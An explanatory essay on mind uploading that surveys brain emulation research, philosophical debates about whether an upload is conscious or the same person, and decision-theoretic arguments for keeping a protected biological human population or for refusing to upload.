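# Keeping biological humans alongside emulations in case uploading is death

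## What uploading is, and how a judgement about it could be wrong

A whole brain emulation is a running computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Uploading means emulating a person's brain with the aim that the person lives on as the emulation. The technology to upload a human being does not exist. Even with better technology, people might not be able to tell whether an uploaded person had survived or had died and left a very good copy behind, because the emulation could have the person's childhood memories and opinions in either case.

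One proposal is to make uploading voluntary and have society maintain a protected population of biological humans, so that if uploading turned out to be death, it would not kill everyone. Whether this policy is wise depends partly on what uploading would do to a brain and what kind of mistake people could make about it.

### From brain to emulation

The usual proposal is to preserve the brain, scan it, reconstruct its wiring and run the result. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how laboratories already do much of this with small animals and pieces of larger brains. Technicians fix the tissue chemically to preserve its structure and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope images each section finely enough to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software aligns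 the images and traces the neurons through the stack, and people then correct its errors, which is slow and expensive. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To run it, modellers describe mathematically how each neuron and synapse responds to its inputs, then attach the model to a robotic or simulated body so that it receives sensory input and has movements to control.

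That last step is difficult because electron microscopy captures very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires. In a worm or a young fish, researchers can record living neurons and adjust the model until it matches. Recording every neuron of a living mammalian brain will probably remain impossible for the foreseeable future, so anyone emulating a human would have to infer function from structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (October 2026) describes a model that keeps the fruit fly's connections fixed but trains one adjustable number for each of them. The network learns to add numbers such as 38 and 45, which no fly does. The same wiring can evidently support very different behaviour, depending on quantities that the wiring map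 does not contain.

An emulation must also reproduce the internal causes of a system's behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from a simulation, which matches the system's outputs but not necessarily their causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Chatbots in the likeness of dead relatives are simulations, so they hardly raise the question of whether the person has survived.

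Current laboratory methods fix and slice the brain, which destroys it, so they point towards destructive uploading. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) reports that many people expect this form may be the first to become feasible. Non-destructive uploading would leave the original brain alive, but it would need something like today's brain scanners with a resolution down to the synapse, and Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon. Gradual uploading is more exotic. In the version he describes, a tiny machine attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to the next, until no biological neurons remain. This also destroys the original brain, but the process might take months, or only hours, and the person could be awake and talking throughout.

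### How far the work has come

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. Researchers have about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*. They have also finished connectomes for the central nervous system of an adult male fruit fly and the brain of an adult female, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Models built on the fly's wiring have correctly predicted neural responses in the circuits for feeding and grooming. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The human equivalent is a piece of temporal cortex of about the same volume, which is 0.00007% of the brain. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes.

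Progress since 2008 has nevertheless been considerable. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, even though fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. They also rated existing brain models on ten dimensions and found none that scored highly on all of them. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, treats a coarse model of the mouse brain as feasible within five years and places a functional "digital twin" of the human brain on a twenty-year horizon. Those dates should be read with caution because they come from an argument for a large coordinated programme. A functional model of the human brain also need not emulate any particular person.

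### Three ways in which the person might not have survived

If an emulation does not behave as the person would have, the fault is in the engineering, and relatives may notice. Even if it does, the claim that the person survived could still fail in three ways. In a consciousness failure, the emulation has no experience. In an identity failure, the emulation is conscious but is a new person, and the one who uploaded is dead. In a case of indeterminacy, no fact settles whether the person survived, so more knowledge would not help.

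If uploading fails to preserve consciousness or identity, people who act on the belief that it preserves them are mistaken. People can also make the opposite mistake, refusing uploading and dying when it would have saved them. If it is indeterminate whether uploading preserves a person, there is no correct judgement.

Whether consciousness failure is a real danger depends on what consciousness requires. Biological theorists, as Chalmers uses the term, hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so no nonbiological system can have it. An emulated brain, however accurate, would then lack consciousness, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. If they are right, every upload, including a gradual one, is a consciousness failure. Chalmers replies that although no one can explain how silicon could be conscious, no one can explain how neurons could be either, and that we know of no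 principled difference between the two that would favour neurons. The reply has some force, but it mostly shifts the burden of proof, because if we don't know how brains produce experience, we also don't know whether their chemistry matters to it.

Functionalists hold that a system made of any material can be conscious if its parts affect one another in the right way. Chalmers thinks this view is closer to the truth, and argues for it with a thought experiment in which machines replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon parts that have exactly the same input and output. The person's consciousness must either vanish suddenly at some point, fade, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would end it completely. If it faded, there would be people who saw only in black and white while sincerely describing the colours of a sunset, badly wrong about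 their own experience although their thinking worked as well as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes far-fetched, so he concludes that consciousness very probably stays, and that a full upload would be conscious too. He openly assumes that computation can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. His argument also depends on a judgement of plausibility that the procedure itself could not check, because a person with perfect replacement parts would report the same experience in all three cases. He accepts that the process could, as a matter of logic, turn everyone into what philosophers call zombies, beings that act as we do but feel nothing.

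Even if the emulation is conscious, it may not be the same person as the original. The usual test case is the teletransporter, which Chalmers takes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The machine destroys a traveller's body and builds a duplicate, exact to the molecule, out of new matter. On bodily accounts of identity, a person lasts only as long as the brain or the living organism does, so the traveller dies in the machine, and so does anyone whose brain is destroyed in uploading. Non-destructive uploading lends this view some support. Suppose a scanner copies Dave's brain and leaves it unharmed. Most people would say that the man who gets up from the table is Dave and that the emulation is a copy. It is then hard to see why killing the man would turn the copy into Dave.

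On psychological accounts, a person survives if their later mental states are continuous in the right way with their earlier ones, above all through memory. The traveller then arrives, and a conscious emulation can carry on the life of the person it came from. One reply to the case of Dave is that he survives as whichever successor is closest to him, which has the odd result that his survival can depend on what happens to some other body. Chalmers prefers to treat the case as fission, like a brain whose two halves go on living in separate bodies. Dave then survives as both successors, and, as Parfit suggested, surviving in this way is what matters even if neither is strictly identical to him. Gradual replacement also supports the psychological account. If surgeons exchange 1% of Dave's brain for silicon each month, no single month's replacement seems to kill him, yet after a hundred months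 he has no biological brain left. If they did the same work in an afternoon or a minute, it is hard to say at what speed, if any, it would become fatal.

A critic can answer that survival comes in degrees, or that somewhere in the middle of the series there is no fact about whether Dave is still there. Parfit held that questions about identity can be empty in this sense. Chalmers finds it more plausible that Dave survives the gradual process, as we survive the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains. He leans towards thinking that a person would also survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure and would hesitate to undergo it.

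### What informed people believe

Most philosophers who have given an answer think that uploading kills. The 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, described mind uploading as the replacement of a brain by a digital emulation and asked whether this was survival or death. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 54.2% of the 1,016 respondents accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% chose survival and 18.8% gave some other answer. (The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) Answers about the teletransporter were more evenly split, with 40.1% of 1,575 respondents choosing death and 35.2% survival. A teletransporter delivers a living human body, which few would doubt is conscious, so some of the extra votes for death in uploading may reflect doubts that computers can be conscious. The comparison is rough because the two groups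 of respondents were not the same.

The survey's other questions help to explain the pessimism. An optimist about uploading will usually want both a functionalist view of consciousness and a psychological account of identity, but only 33.0% of respondents favoured functionalism and only 43.7% favoured the psychological account. A person's theory also doesn't settle their verdict. Chalmers reports that in the earlier survey of 2009, 22% of those who held a psychological view thought that the teletransporter kills.

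Biostasis is the long-term preservation of people in the hope that later technology can revive them, and emulation is one proposed method of revival. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 46 biostasis practitioners, most of them researchers, and 22 replied. Sixteen of the 22 (73%) at least leaned towards the view that an optimal emulation would be genuine revival with continuity of experience, five (23%) at least leaned against it, and one was unsure.

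McKenzie and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. They recruited through the speakers at a biostasis conference and through their own professional networks, and practitioners have financial and personal reasons for optimism. The most popular answer, "mostly or fully", combines people who have reservations with people who have none. Some respondents may have had conditions in mind, such as the emulation running on brain-like hardware. Respondents with no interest in biostasis for themselves could answer as they imagined an acquaintance who had signed up would, so a few of the 22 replies may be guesses about someone else's opinion. A respondent could also regard emulation as revival without thinking it desirable. Even among cryonicists, only about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter, according to a survey that McKenzie and colleagues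 cite.

Few philosophers explicitly support indeterminacy. Respondents to the PhilPapers survey could answer that there was "no fact of the matter", and McKenzie and colleagues note that 7.5% of the philosophers did so on the teletransporter question, while another 10.1% were agnostic or undecided.

Both polls measure opinion. PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 23% completed the survey. Many of those who answered the uploading question had volunteered for extra questions. The practitioners are a small, self-selected group who have committed part of their careers to the idea that revival is possible. Nobody in either poll had an emulated human to examine, and it is not obvious what they would have looked for in one. The polls do show that people who know the arguments well still disagree.

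### Deciding before the question is settled

Some people may have to choose while the disagreement lasts, and a few are in effect choosing now. Chalmers points out that anyone with enough money or suitable insurance can already arrange to have their brain preserved at death and leave instructions for its later treatment. Someone who believes in uploading might authorise a scan as soon as the technology is good enough. A sceptic might ask to wait until medicine can repair the brain itself, which could take a very long time. On average, the practitioners put the chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025 at 62%, compared with 23% for conventional cell repair. They gave molecular nanotechnology 53%, but one version of it would rebuild the body out of new atoms, much like Parfit's teletransporter, so a sceptic might object to that too.

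The living could face a similar choice. Chalmers would happily upload gradually, but he warns that this option may not be available in his lifetime. A dying person who can only upload destructively cannot wait for philosophers to agree, and will either risk it or die in the ordinary way.

A whole society could also come to see the question as settled when it is not. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious, and the belief that gradual uploading kills people will come to seem faintly ridiculous. He may well be right about how people would react, but they would react the same way if gradual uploading did kill people, because their friends and relatives would behave the same. By the time anyone found a reason to reconsider, many of the original brains might no longer exist.

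## The case for keeping a biological population

If everyone had uploaded and uploading turned out to be death, there would be nobody left to save. The hedge is a policy meant to prevent that, and it has four parts. Uploading is voluntary, so nobody has to do it and nobody stops those who want to. A population of biological humans goes on living beside the emulations and replaces itself from one generation to the next. Society reserves land, energy and income for this protected population. And the protected population is independent enough to outlive a wrong verdict. (A wrong verdict can be a mistake in either direction, but the hedge is mainly a precaution against too much optimism about uploading.)

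Free choice would not guarantee that a biological population survived, because everyone might choose to upload. Biological humans with no resources of their own might be unable to afford land and food in an economy of faster and cheaper minds. The need for independence is less obvious, because emulations without experience would still behave like people and keep running the farms and power stations. Biological humans who depended on them would not go hungry merely because the belief that uploading preserves people was wrong. But they would be in danger if the emulations lost interest in supporting them, and if they discovered the mistake, they would still be unable to live without the machines that had replaced everyone else. They would also need to form their own opinions, since people who came to share the majority's confidence in uploading would have little reason to stay biological.

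Keeping a biological population could be worthwhile for two reasons. It has insurance value if something good would remain after people wrongly concluded that uploading is survival, even if no one ever discovered the mistake. It has option value if people could learn more and then change course. The case for the policy can start with insurance value, because that doesn't depend on there being something to learn or someone able to act on it.

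### Who has proposed what

Published work describes the danger that emulations pose to biological humans more often than it proposes a remedy. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, describes the danger in *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World* (Scientific American, 2016), a review of the economist Robin Hanson's book about a world of emulations, or "ems", *The Age of Em*. Baum says ems might become very powerful because they could think much faster than we do, on faster hardware, and because they could copy themselves like any other file, so that a single uploaded brain might become a vast population. In Hanson's scenario, ems dominate the economy, while some biological humans live at its margins on income from their investments and the rest die out. Baum thinks even this is too optimistic. He expects the ems to find a way to take the investment income as well,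 leaving biological humans to survive only on ems' charity.

Replacement by ems might be tolerable if the ems had lives worth living. Baum allows that they might have emotions as good as ours, or different and less pleasant ones. His greatest worry is that they might have none, in which case everything that makes human life worthwhile could disappear while the economy went on growing. He notes that some theories of consciousness suggest ems would be conscious, but he thinks the science is far from settled. He concludes that the chance of uploads being unconscious is a reason not to upload.

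That is a reason for caution, but Baum does not say how strong the reason is, and he does not propose a protected population. He considers slowing the neuroscience and imaging research that uploading would need, but points out that this research also helps medicine, among other things, and that its benefits probably outweigh the risks for now. A protected population would instead let uploading go ahead while ensuring that a mistake about consciousness did not affect everyone.

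In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec described something much closer to a full policy, for a different reason. He expects robots to do practically all work by about the middle of this century. Humans would live on taxes from robot industries, effectively a pension for the whole species, and only humans would vote. They would write laws directly into the software of robot companies, so that the companies would not want to break them. A human who converted into a robot would have no such laws built in, and Moravec thinks such a person could become seriously dangerous. Some people would convert in secret if governments banned it, but if conversion were unrestricted, transformed humans might trample the planet, perhaps by accident.

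His compromise is to let people on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wants more must give up the legal standing of a human being, which includes police protection, the subsidised income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they receive a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space, and complete freedom there.

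Moravec's plan contains much of the hedge. Conversion is voluntary, and a human population continues, with an income and a planet that the converts may not live on. What people would lose by leaving would probably also make them hesitate. But Moravec wants to protect humans from powerful ex-humans, and he shows no concern that conversion might kill the people who undergo it. His humans also depend entirely on machines that they could not replace. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), he mused in a later book that people might end up with the status of animals in a nature preserve, or of pets.

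Moravec uses the word "hedging" when he suggests that voters might allow one copy of a person to stay on Earth while a bolder copy emigrates. The copy that stays would have its psychology altered so that it prefers to stay, which makes this an odd sort of hedge. It would still give the person some protection if the one who stayed was the original.

Moravec's humans depend on the machine economy, but in *Life 3.0* the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines biological humans who mostly ignore it. He describes an Earth divided into machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones. Inhabitants of the human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and machines of human-level intelligence or above. Their property is safe because the superintelligent machines, which hold all the real power, have agreed on a single rule, the protection of private property. The zones' founders also forbade selling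 land there to non-humans. The inhabitants trade little with the machines, much as the Amish keep apart from the modern economy, and live somewhat better than most people do today. Only a small fraction of humanity chooses this life.

Tegmark offers this "libertarian utopia" as one scenario among several and says he doubts that it would last. Conn's summary of the book, *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017), lists twelve scenarios, including an "egalitarian utopia" in which humans and uploads coexist because society has abolished property and guarantees everyone an income. There are thus at least three suggestions for how biological humans might support themselves: taxing machines, owning land, and receiving a guaranteed income. Taxes and a guaranteed income require others to keep paying every year, while landowners mainly need others to stay off their land.

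Enthusiasts for uploading also expect some humans to remain biological. In *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, an article for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, Ulrich gives free choice as an important reason. He hopes emulations would get their materials from asteroids and their energy from solar arrays, so that they wouldn't compete with biological people for the Earth. He also reports Joe Strout's suggestion that emulated people could maintain enclosed habitats, with air, water and food, if the Earth became uninhabitable. The biological population would then depend completely on the emulations' goodwill. Ulrich attributes this population to preference and, for a time, to unequal access to the technology, and does not treat it as a precaution.

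In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest giving digital minds almost all resources and humans a small share, partly to hedge against moral error. But they also hold that accurate brain emulations would be conscious and that a person can survive as one, so the error they have in mind is presumably about whose welfare to promote and how much, rather than about whether uploading is death.

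None of these authors states the whole policy. The danger comes from Baum and others, the legal separation from Moravec, the protected land and the independence from Tegmark, and the idea of setting something aside in case of error from Bostrom and Shulman. It takes a further argument to combine these parts on the grounds that uploading might be death and nobody might be able to tell.

### Why more uploads would not spread the risk

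People usually reduce risk by spreading it. Suppose all 8 billion people undergo an operation with a one in five chance of killing each patient, independently of the others. With so many patients, it is almost certain that about 1.6 billion will die and about 6.4 billion will live. Suppose instead that there is a one in five chance that uploading is death, and all 8 billion people upload. The expected number of deaths from uploading is still 1.6 billion, but the actual number will be either zero or 8 billion.

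An error about whether emulations are conscious would affect every upload. If consciousness is essentially biological, no emulation has any experience, however good the scan. Uploading more people would expose more of them to this risk without reducing it. Keeping backup copies or spreading the emulations over many data centres would not help either, because if an emulation lacks experience for this reason, so do all its copies.

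Those measures do protect against ordinary disasters. A mixed population adds to that protection, even if uploading works perfectly, because each group might survive some disasters that would destroy the other. Baum points out that the ems in Hanson's scenario might live in a few giant cities, so a few large bombs could destroy them all. Biological humans scattered over the countryside might survive such a war. Ulrich notes that emulations need neither air nor water, and could outlast biological humans on an overheating Earth.

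The risk that uploading is death differs somewhat between methods. A person might survive gradual replacement but not a destructive scan, or an emulation might be conscious on hardware built like a brain but not on an ordinary computer. A society that used several methods would then lose some people and keep others, so using several is probably sensible. But if only biological systems can be conscious, which is the case Baum fears, every method fails and only the people who have not uploaded survive.

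The protected population therefore has to remain biological. If its members accepted artificial neurons, a few more in each generation, they would gradually take on the same risk as the emulations. Tegmark's ban on enhanced people would prevent this, but it is much stricter than the argument requires. Nobody thinks that a pacemaker threatens consciousness. Brain repairs are harder to decide, because a strict rule would deny treatment to people who need it, while a lax one could eventually expose the population to the risk it was meant to avoid.

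Everyone could believe that uploading is safe even if it kills everyone who does it. *P-zombie universe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how this might lead to extinction without force or fraud. In its scenario, digital people live in far better surroundings than any biological human, with no unnecessary pain, and society generally believes they are conscious and have rights. Many or most people would then upload if they could. If everyone did, and none of the resulting minds had any experience, the result would be "consensual extinction", in the post's words. Each person would have chosen reasonably, and because they all had the same evidence, nobody would have chosen differently. A protected population would prevent this only if at least some people stayed biological for reasons that did not depend on the general opinion, or if the policy gave them other reasons to stay.

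People can take the danger seriously without believing that zombies are possible. A reader of the post points out that the philosopher Ned Block thinks zombies are impossible but also thinks that only biological minds can be conscious. These views are compatible because a zombie would be a physical duplicate of a conscious person, while an emulation copies the brain's organisation in a different material, and Block thinks the material matters to consciousness. Chalmers disagrees with him on both questions, holding that zombies are possible and that non-biological minds can be conscious.

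### Whom the hedge can protect

Keeping a biological population as a hedge can protect the continuation of conscious humanity, but it cannot protect the individuals who upload. If uploading is death and 99% of 8 billion people upload, 7.92 billion people die, though the survival of the other 80 million may still be immensely important.

Calling the biological population "insurance" can hide who benefits from it. A person who insures a house gets the money if it burns down. A person who uploads under the hedge bears the whole risk to their own life, and if uploading turns out to be death, the benefit goes to somebody else. A thriving biological population therefore gives no particular person a reason to feel safer about uploading, and governments that adopted the hedge would have to be careful not to advertise it as if it did.

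Non-destructive uploading is a partial exception, since the original person survives whatever the truth about emulations. The original is in the same position as Moravec's copy who stays at home, but without the adjustment to its psychology. This protects the original person for an ordinary lifetime, but it only delays the loss for humanity unless these people also have children who remain biological.

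If uploading does preserve people, the 80 million who stay biological may die of old age when they could have lived much longer. Staying is voluntary under the hedge, but the society that encouraged them to stay would have played a part in their deaths.

### A worked example

A simple calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when the hedge is worth having. Suppose the chance that uploading is death is *p* = 0.2, where death means that the emulations aren't conscious and their lives are worth nothing. A full population of successful uploads is worth 1 and a full biological population is worth 0.1, because uploads may live longer and better than we do. If conscious humanity survives in any numbers, that adds a further value *V*, initially set to 1.

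If everyone uploads, the total is 1 + 1 = 2 if uploading is survival and 0 if it is death. If nobody uploads, the total is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 either way. If 1% stay biological and uploading is survival, the emulations contribute 0.99, the biological humans 0.001, and *V* another 1, for a total of 1.991. If uploading is death, that total falls to 0.001 + 1 = 1.001. The expected value of a policy weights its two results by 0.8 and 0.2. Its largest regret is the most it can fall short of the policy that would have been best, given how things turned out.

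| Policy | Uploading is survival | Uploading is death | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All upload | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| None upload | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 1% stay | 1.991 | 1.001 | 1.793 | 0.099 |

The hedge has the highest expected value and by far the smallest regret. It loses almost nothing if uploading works, because 99% of people get the benefit, and it still secures *V* if uploading fails.

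This result comes almost entirely from *V*. If *V* is 0, "all upload" has the highest expected value, at 0.8, against 0.793 for the hedge and 0.1 for "none upload". Keeping 1% of people biological loses 0.009 if uploading works, because their lives are worth less than they would have been as uploads, and gains only 0.001 if uploading fails. With a four-in-five chance that uploading works, the expected loss is larger than the expected gain. *V* changes this because the hedge secures all of it with 1% of the population, whereas the other values in the table scale with the number of people concerned.

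The break-even point is easy to find. The expected cost of the hedge is 0.8 × 0.009, or 0.0072, and its expected gain is 0.2 × (0.001 + *V*). The gain is larger when *V* exceeds 0.035. In general, if a share *s* of people stay and a full biological population is worth *b*, the hedge beats universal uploading when

*V* > *s*(1 − *p* − *b*) / *p*.

So *V* need not be large here. Someone who thought the continuation of conscious humanity was worth even a twentieth as much as a full population of happy uploads should prefer the hedge. But the threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If the chance of death is only 1%, *V* must exceed 0.89. If *p* is still 0.2 but 10% of people have to stay instead of 1%, *V* must exceed 0.35. The example also assumes that 1% of humanity is enough to secure *V* and that its protection never fails. If the protection had a one in ten chance of lasting, *V* would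 have to be roughly ten times as large.

Risk aversion can also give some support to the hedge. A cautious planner might give more weight to a small gain when starting from nothing than to an equal gain when starting from plenty. One common way to represent this is to take the square root of each result before averaging. With *V* at 0, universal uploading then scores 0.8 and the hedge scores 0.803. A planner who only wanted to minimize the largest possible regret would also choose the hedge, whose largest regret is 0.099, against 0.1 for universal uploading. With these numbers, caution alone makes a weak case for the hedge, and a stronger case requires a benefit that a small population can secure.

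Whether there is such a thing is a question about values, on which people differ. *P-zombie universe* counts a future with a very small human population among unconscious machines as a catastrophe in its own right, which it calls "tragic curtailment". On a view that adds up the good experiences in the universe, *V* would be small unless the survivors could eventually grow into a large civilisation, because a few million comfortable people are a tiny fraction of what there might have been. A negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might think *V* worthless or worse, since, as a commenter on the post observes, a universe without experience contains no suffering. Many other people would give *V* a substantial value because they would find the extinction of all conscious human life terrible in a way that the number of lives lost does not capture.

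The table also counts the lives of the dead as missing, but adds no further loss for the deaths of billions of people who expected to live. If the death of a whole population counts as a further loss *D*, the hedge's expected value falls by 0.198 × *D*, because it exposes 99% of people to that risk, while the value of "none upload" is unchanged. The hedge is still better than universal uploading, but for someone who gives these deaths enough weight that *D* exceeds 3.5, "none upload" is better than both.

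### What the protected population would insure

If emulations turn out not to be conscious, a protected biological population would preserve conscious humanity, and only its members and the animals would have any experience. The emulations might even be useful to the remaining humans. *P-zombie universe* describes, as one of its better outcomes, a world in which unconscious digital minds do the unfulfilling work while all the physical humans live in luxury, and suggests that this could be better than never having invented digital minds. Even if most of humanity had died by uploading, the survivors could still have good lives and descendants.

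If uploading fails only to preserve personal identity, the emulations are still conscious. They remember human childhoods, speak human languages and care about the people their originals loved. A protected biological population is therefore not needed to keep conscious experience in the world. Baum's warning about the loss of human emotion applies only in a milder form, which is that the emulations' emotions might be less good than ours.

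The case for the hedge is much weaker if the only possible failure is an identity failure. If the chance of failure is still 0.2, and the successors' lives and their continuation of humanity count at full value, "All upload" scores 2 − 0.2*D*, because the only loss is the deaths of the people who upload. "None upload" scores 1.1. The hedge scores 1.991 − 0.198*D*, which is always between the other two scores or equal to both. Everyone should upload if *D* is less than 4.5, and nobody should if it is more. Keeping 1% of people biological is never the best policy, because each person who stays avoids one possible death and gives up one probable benefit, and this trade-off is the same however many others stay.

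A defender of the hedge can reply that other things matter besides having conscious successors. Someone might value the survival of at least some of the people who were alive before uploading began, unbroken family lines from our ancestors, or a human way of life that includes bodies and births. A small population could secure any of these, so each could replace *V* in the table. But these concerns are narrower than a concern for the existence of consciousness, and many people who dread a world of zombies might be fairly content with a world of conscious successors who remembered them.

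The value of the hedge therefore depends on how likely each kind of failure is. If the original 0.2 probability of failure is split equally between the two kinds, and the successors in an identity failure count in full with no extra weight for the deaths, then *V* must exceed 0.08 instead of 0.035 for the hedge to beat universal uploading. Someone who doubts uploading because they think consciousness depends on biology has a strong reason to want a protected population, but a functionalist who doubts it only because a copy is not the original has much less reason to want one and may care more about persuading people not to upload.

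## The case for refusing to upload at all

Some people would rather persuade everyone not to upload than keep a reserve of people who haven't. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, gives them an argument that doesn't depend on knowing whether uploading is death. He claims that a real chance of death makes uploading imprudent for nearly everyone who will ever have the option. He doesn't argue that uploading is immoral or call for a ban.

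Agar's opponent is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to replace their neurons with electronics and become millions of times more intelligent. Agar counts it as uploading when a whole mind is copied into a computer at once, and also when a gradual replacement reaches the point where electronics do most of the person's thinking. Someone who converts slowly therefore faces the same bet as someone who is copied all at once, although it may be hard to say exactly when they make it.

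### Searle's Wager

Agar names the bet after John Searle, who argued in 1980 that computers cannot think. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book, written in English, that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in response to those passed in. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle thinks a computer likewise handles symbols without understanding them. If he is right, every emulation is a consciousness failure, however well it talks.

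The wager doesn't require Searle to be right. It requires that a reasonable person cannot rule him out, and Agar points out that even Kurzweil accepts that science alone cannot settle every question about consciousness. Philosophers are still arguing about the room, as *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (2026) illustrates. Agar sets out four outcomes:

| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
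|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A: you live, with enhancements that leave your brain intact | B: you live the same life, and have escaped death |
| Upload and destroy the brain | C: you live, with much greater enhancements | D: you are dead, and an unconscious machine has replaced you |

Agar models his argument on Pascal's, which holds that even a doubter should bet on God because any chance of an infinite prize is worth taking. Nothing in Agar's table is infinite, so the probabilities matter. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that Kurzweil is right. That person could defend Kurzweil's view vigorously in a debate, but would still have to accept a chance of perhaps 20% that Searle is right. Agar contends that 20% or even less is enough to make uploading irrational, because he argues that the people who face this choice will have a great deal to lose and not very much to gain.

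People who are offered uploading could lose centuries of life if it kills them, because medicine may already have stopped them from ageing. Agar borrows the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's idea of "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new therapies add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. Anyone who reached it could expect to live for about a thousand years in their own body. De Grey's dates could be wrong without weakening the argument, as long as medicine reaches this point before uploading becomes possible. Agar thinks this is likely because uploading requires both a complete understanding of the brain and a way to convert everything relevant in it into computation.

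Agar compares the gains from uploading to lottery prizes. Most people would not swap a one-in-ten chance of $1 million for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. Likewise, an ageless person with a few brain implants would already have good health, learn languages easily and play better bridge. Uploading could add far greater powers, but we have few desires specifically for such powers. Agar suspects that they could even make life worse. A parent who became a vastly greater mind might stop caring about their children, and most parents would find that thought as chilling as becoming unable to protect them.

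### How much better uploading would have to be

Let the life of someone who refuses be worth *a*, the life of a successful upload *c*, and death nothing. If *p* is again the chance that uploading is death, uploading has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*c*, so it is the better bet when

*c*/*a* > 1/(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.2 the break-even ratio is 1.25. Someone with Agar's 20% doubt should therefore upload, despite the risk of death, if a successful upload's life would be more than 25% better than the life they already have, and should refuse if it would be less than 25% better.

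The next table applies the formula to invented figures, in years of good life or their equivalent. Uploading now is a better bet than never uploading if the chance of death is below the figure in the last column.

| Person | Refusing (*a*) | Successful upload (*c*) | *c*/*a* | Upload if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months to live | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 99.95% |
| Forty years to live | 40 | 1,000 | 25 | 96% |
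| Ageless, upload's life a quarter better | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Ageless, upload's life no better | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0% |

The case for refusing to upload depends mostly on whether biological humans can extend their lives. If they can't, a person with forty years left should prefer uploading to a natural death, even if they think uploading will probably kill them. Someone who discounts later years so steeply that living 25 times as long is only five times as good should still upload if *p*, the probability that uploading kills them, is below 80%.

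John Danaher's early commentary *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011) reduces Agar's case to two propositions, that death is much worse than living for the people who face this choice, and that a successful upload's life is not much better than the one they have. Danaher found that together these support refusal for some values, but he could not show that they always do. They don't always support it. Suppose death counts as zero and a successful upload's life (*c*) is worth 1.2 times the present one (*a*). If the probability that uploading is death (*p*) is 0.2, uploading is worth 0.96*a* and refusing is better, but if *p* is 0.1, uploading is worth 1.08*a* and is the better choice.

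The chance that Searle is right changes the decision only when *c*/*a* is in a narrow range, which runs from 1 to 1.25 if *p* is 0.2. Above that range, a person should upload despite the risk of death, and below it they should refuse even if they are certain to survive.

Agar's conclusion therefore depends on a very strong version of his claim about diminishing value. Suppose uploading gives a person a hundred times as much of whatever makes life good. If that made life only ten times as valuable, as it would under a square-root rule, uploading would be the better bet until the chance of death reached 90%. Refusing at a 20% chance of death is justified only if the hundredfold gain makes life no more than 25% more valuable. The lottery example doesn't show that people value things this way, because its larger prize is a hundred times less likely than the smaller one, whereas a successful upload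 is only a fifth less likely than the life the person already has. Losing a lottery also doesn't kill anyone, so the example is weak evidence about how people should gamble when they could die.

Agar needs people to be close to satiation, so that they have nearly all they want and more adds almost nothing. His remarks about desire make that plausible for godlike intelligence, since hardly anyone has a settled wish for it. They are less convincing about safety. An ageless body can still drown, while an emulation with backups might survive the loss of any one machine. People with a thousand years ahead of them may care a lot about that difference. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that a small chance of anti-ageing treatment and uploading could make the far future dominate a person's expected well-being. If so, *c* could be enormous. But anti-ageing treatment also raises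 *a*, so their argument doesn't by itself show that the ratio is large.

The other possibility is that *c* is smaller than *a*. According to *Weak transhumanism* (2023), Agar's wider objection to radical enhancement is that enhanced people would find their earlier lives boring and irrelevant, which would in effect kill off their past selves. This would count against Kurzweil's plans even if Searle were wrong. However, the objection applies to becoming a superintelligence, and Danaher (2014) notes in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* that uploading need not involve that. An emulation of ordinary intelligence would escape the objection, but it would also have fewer advantages over an ageless body.

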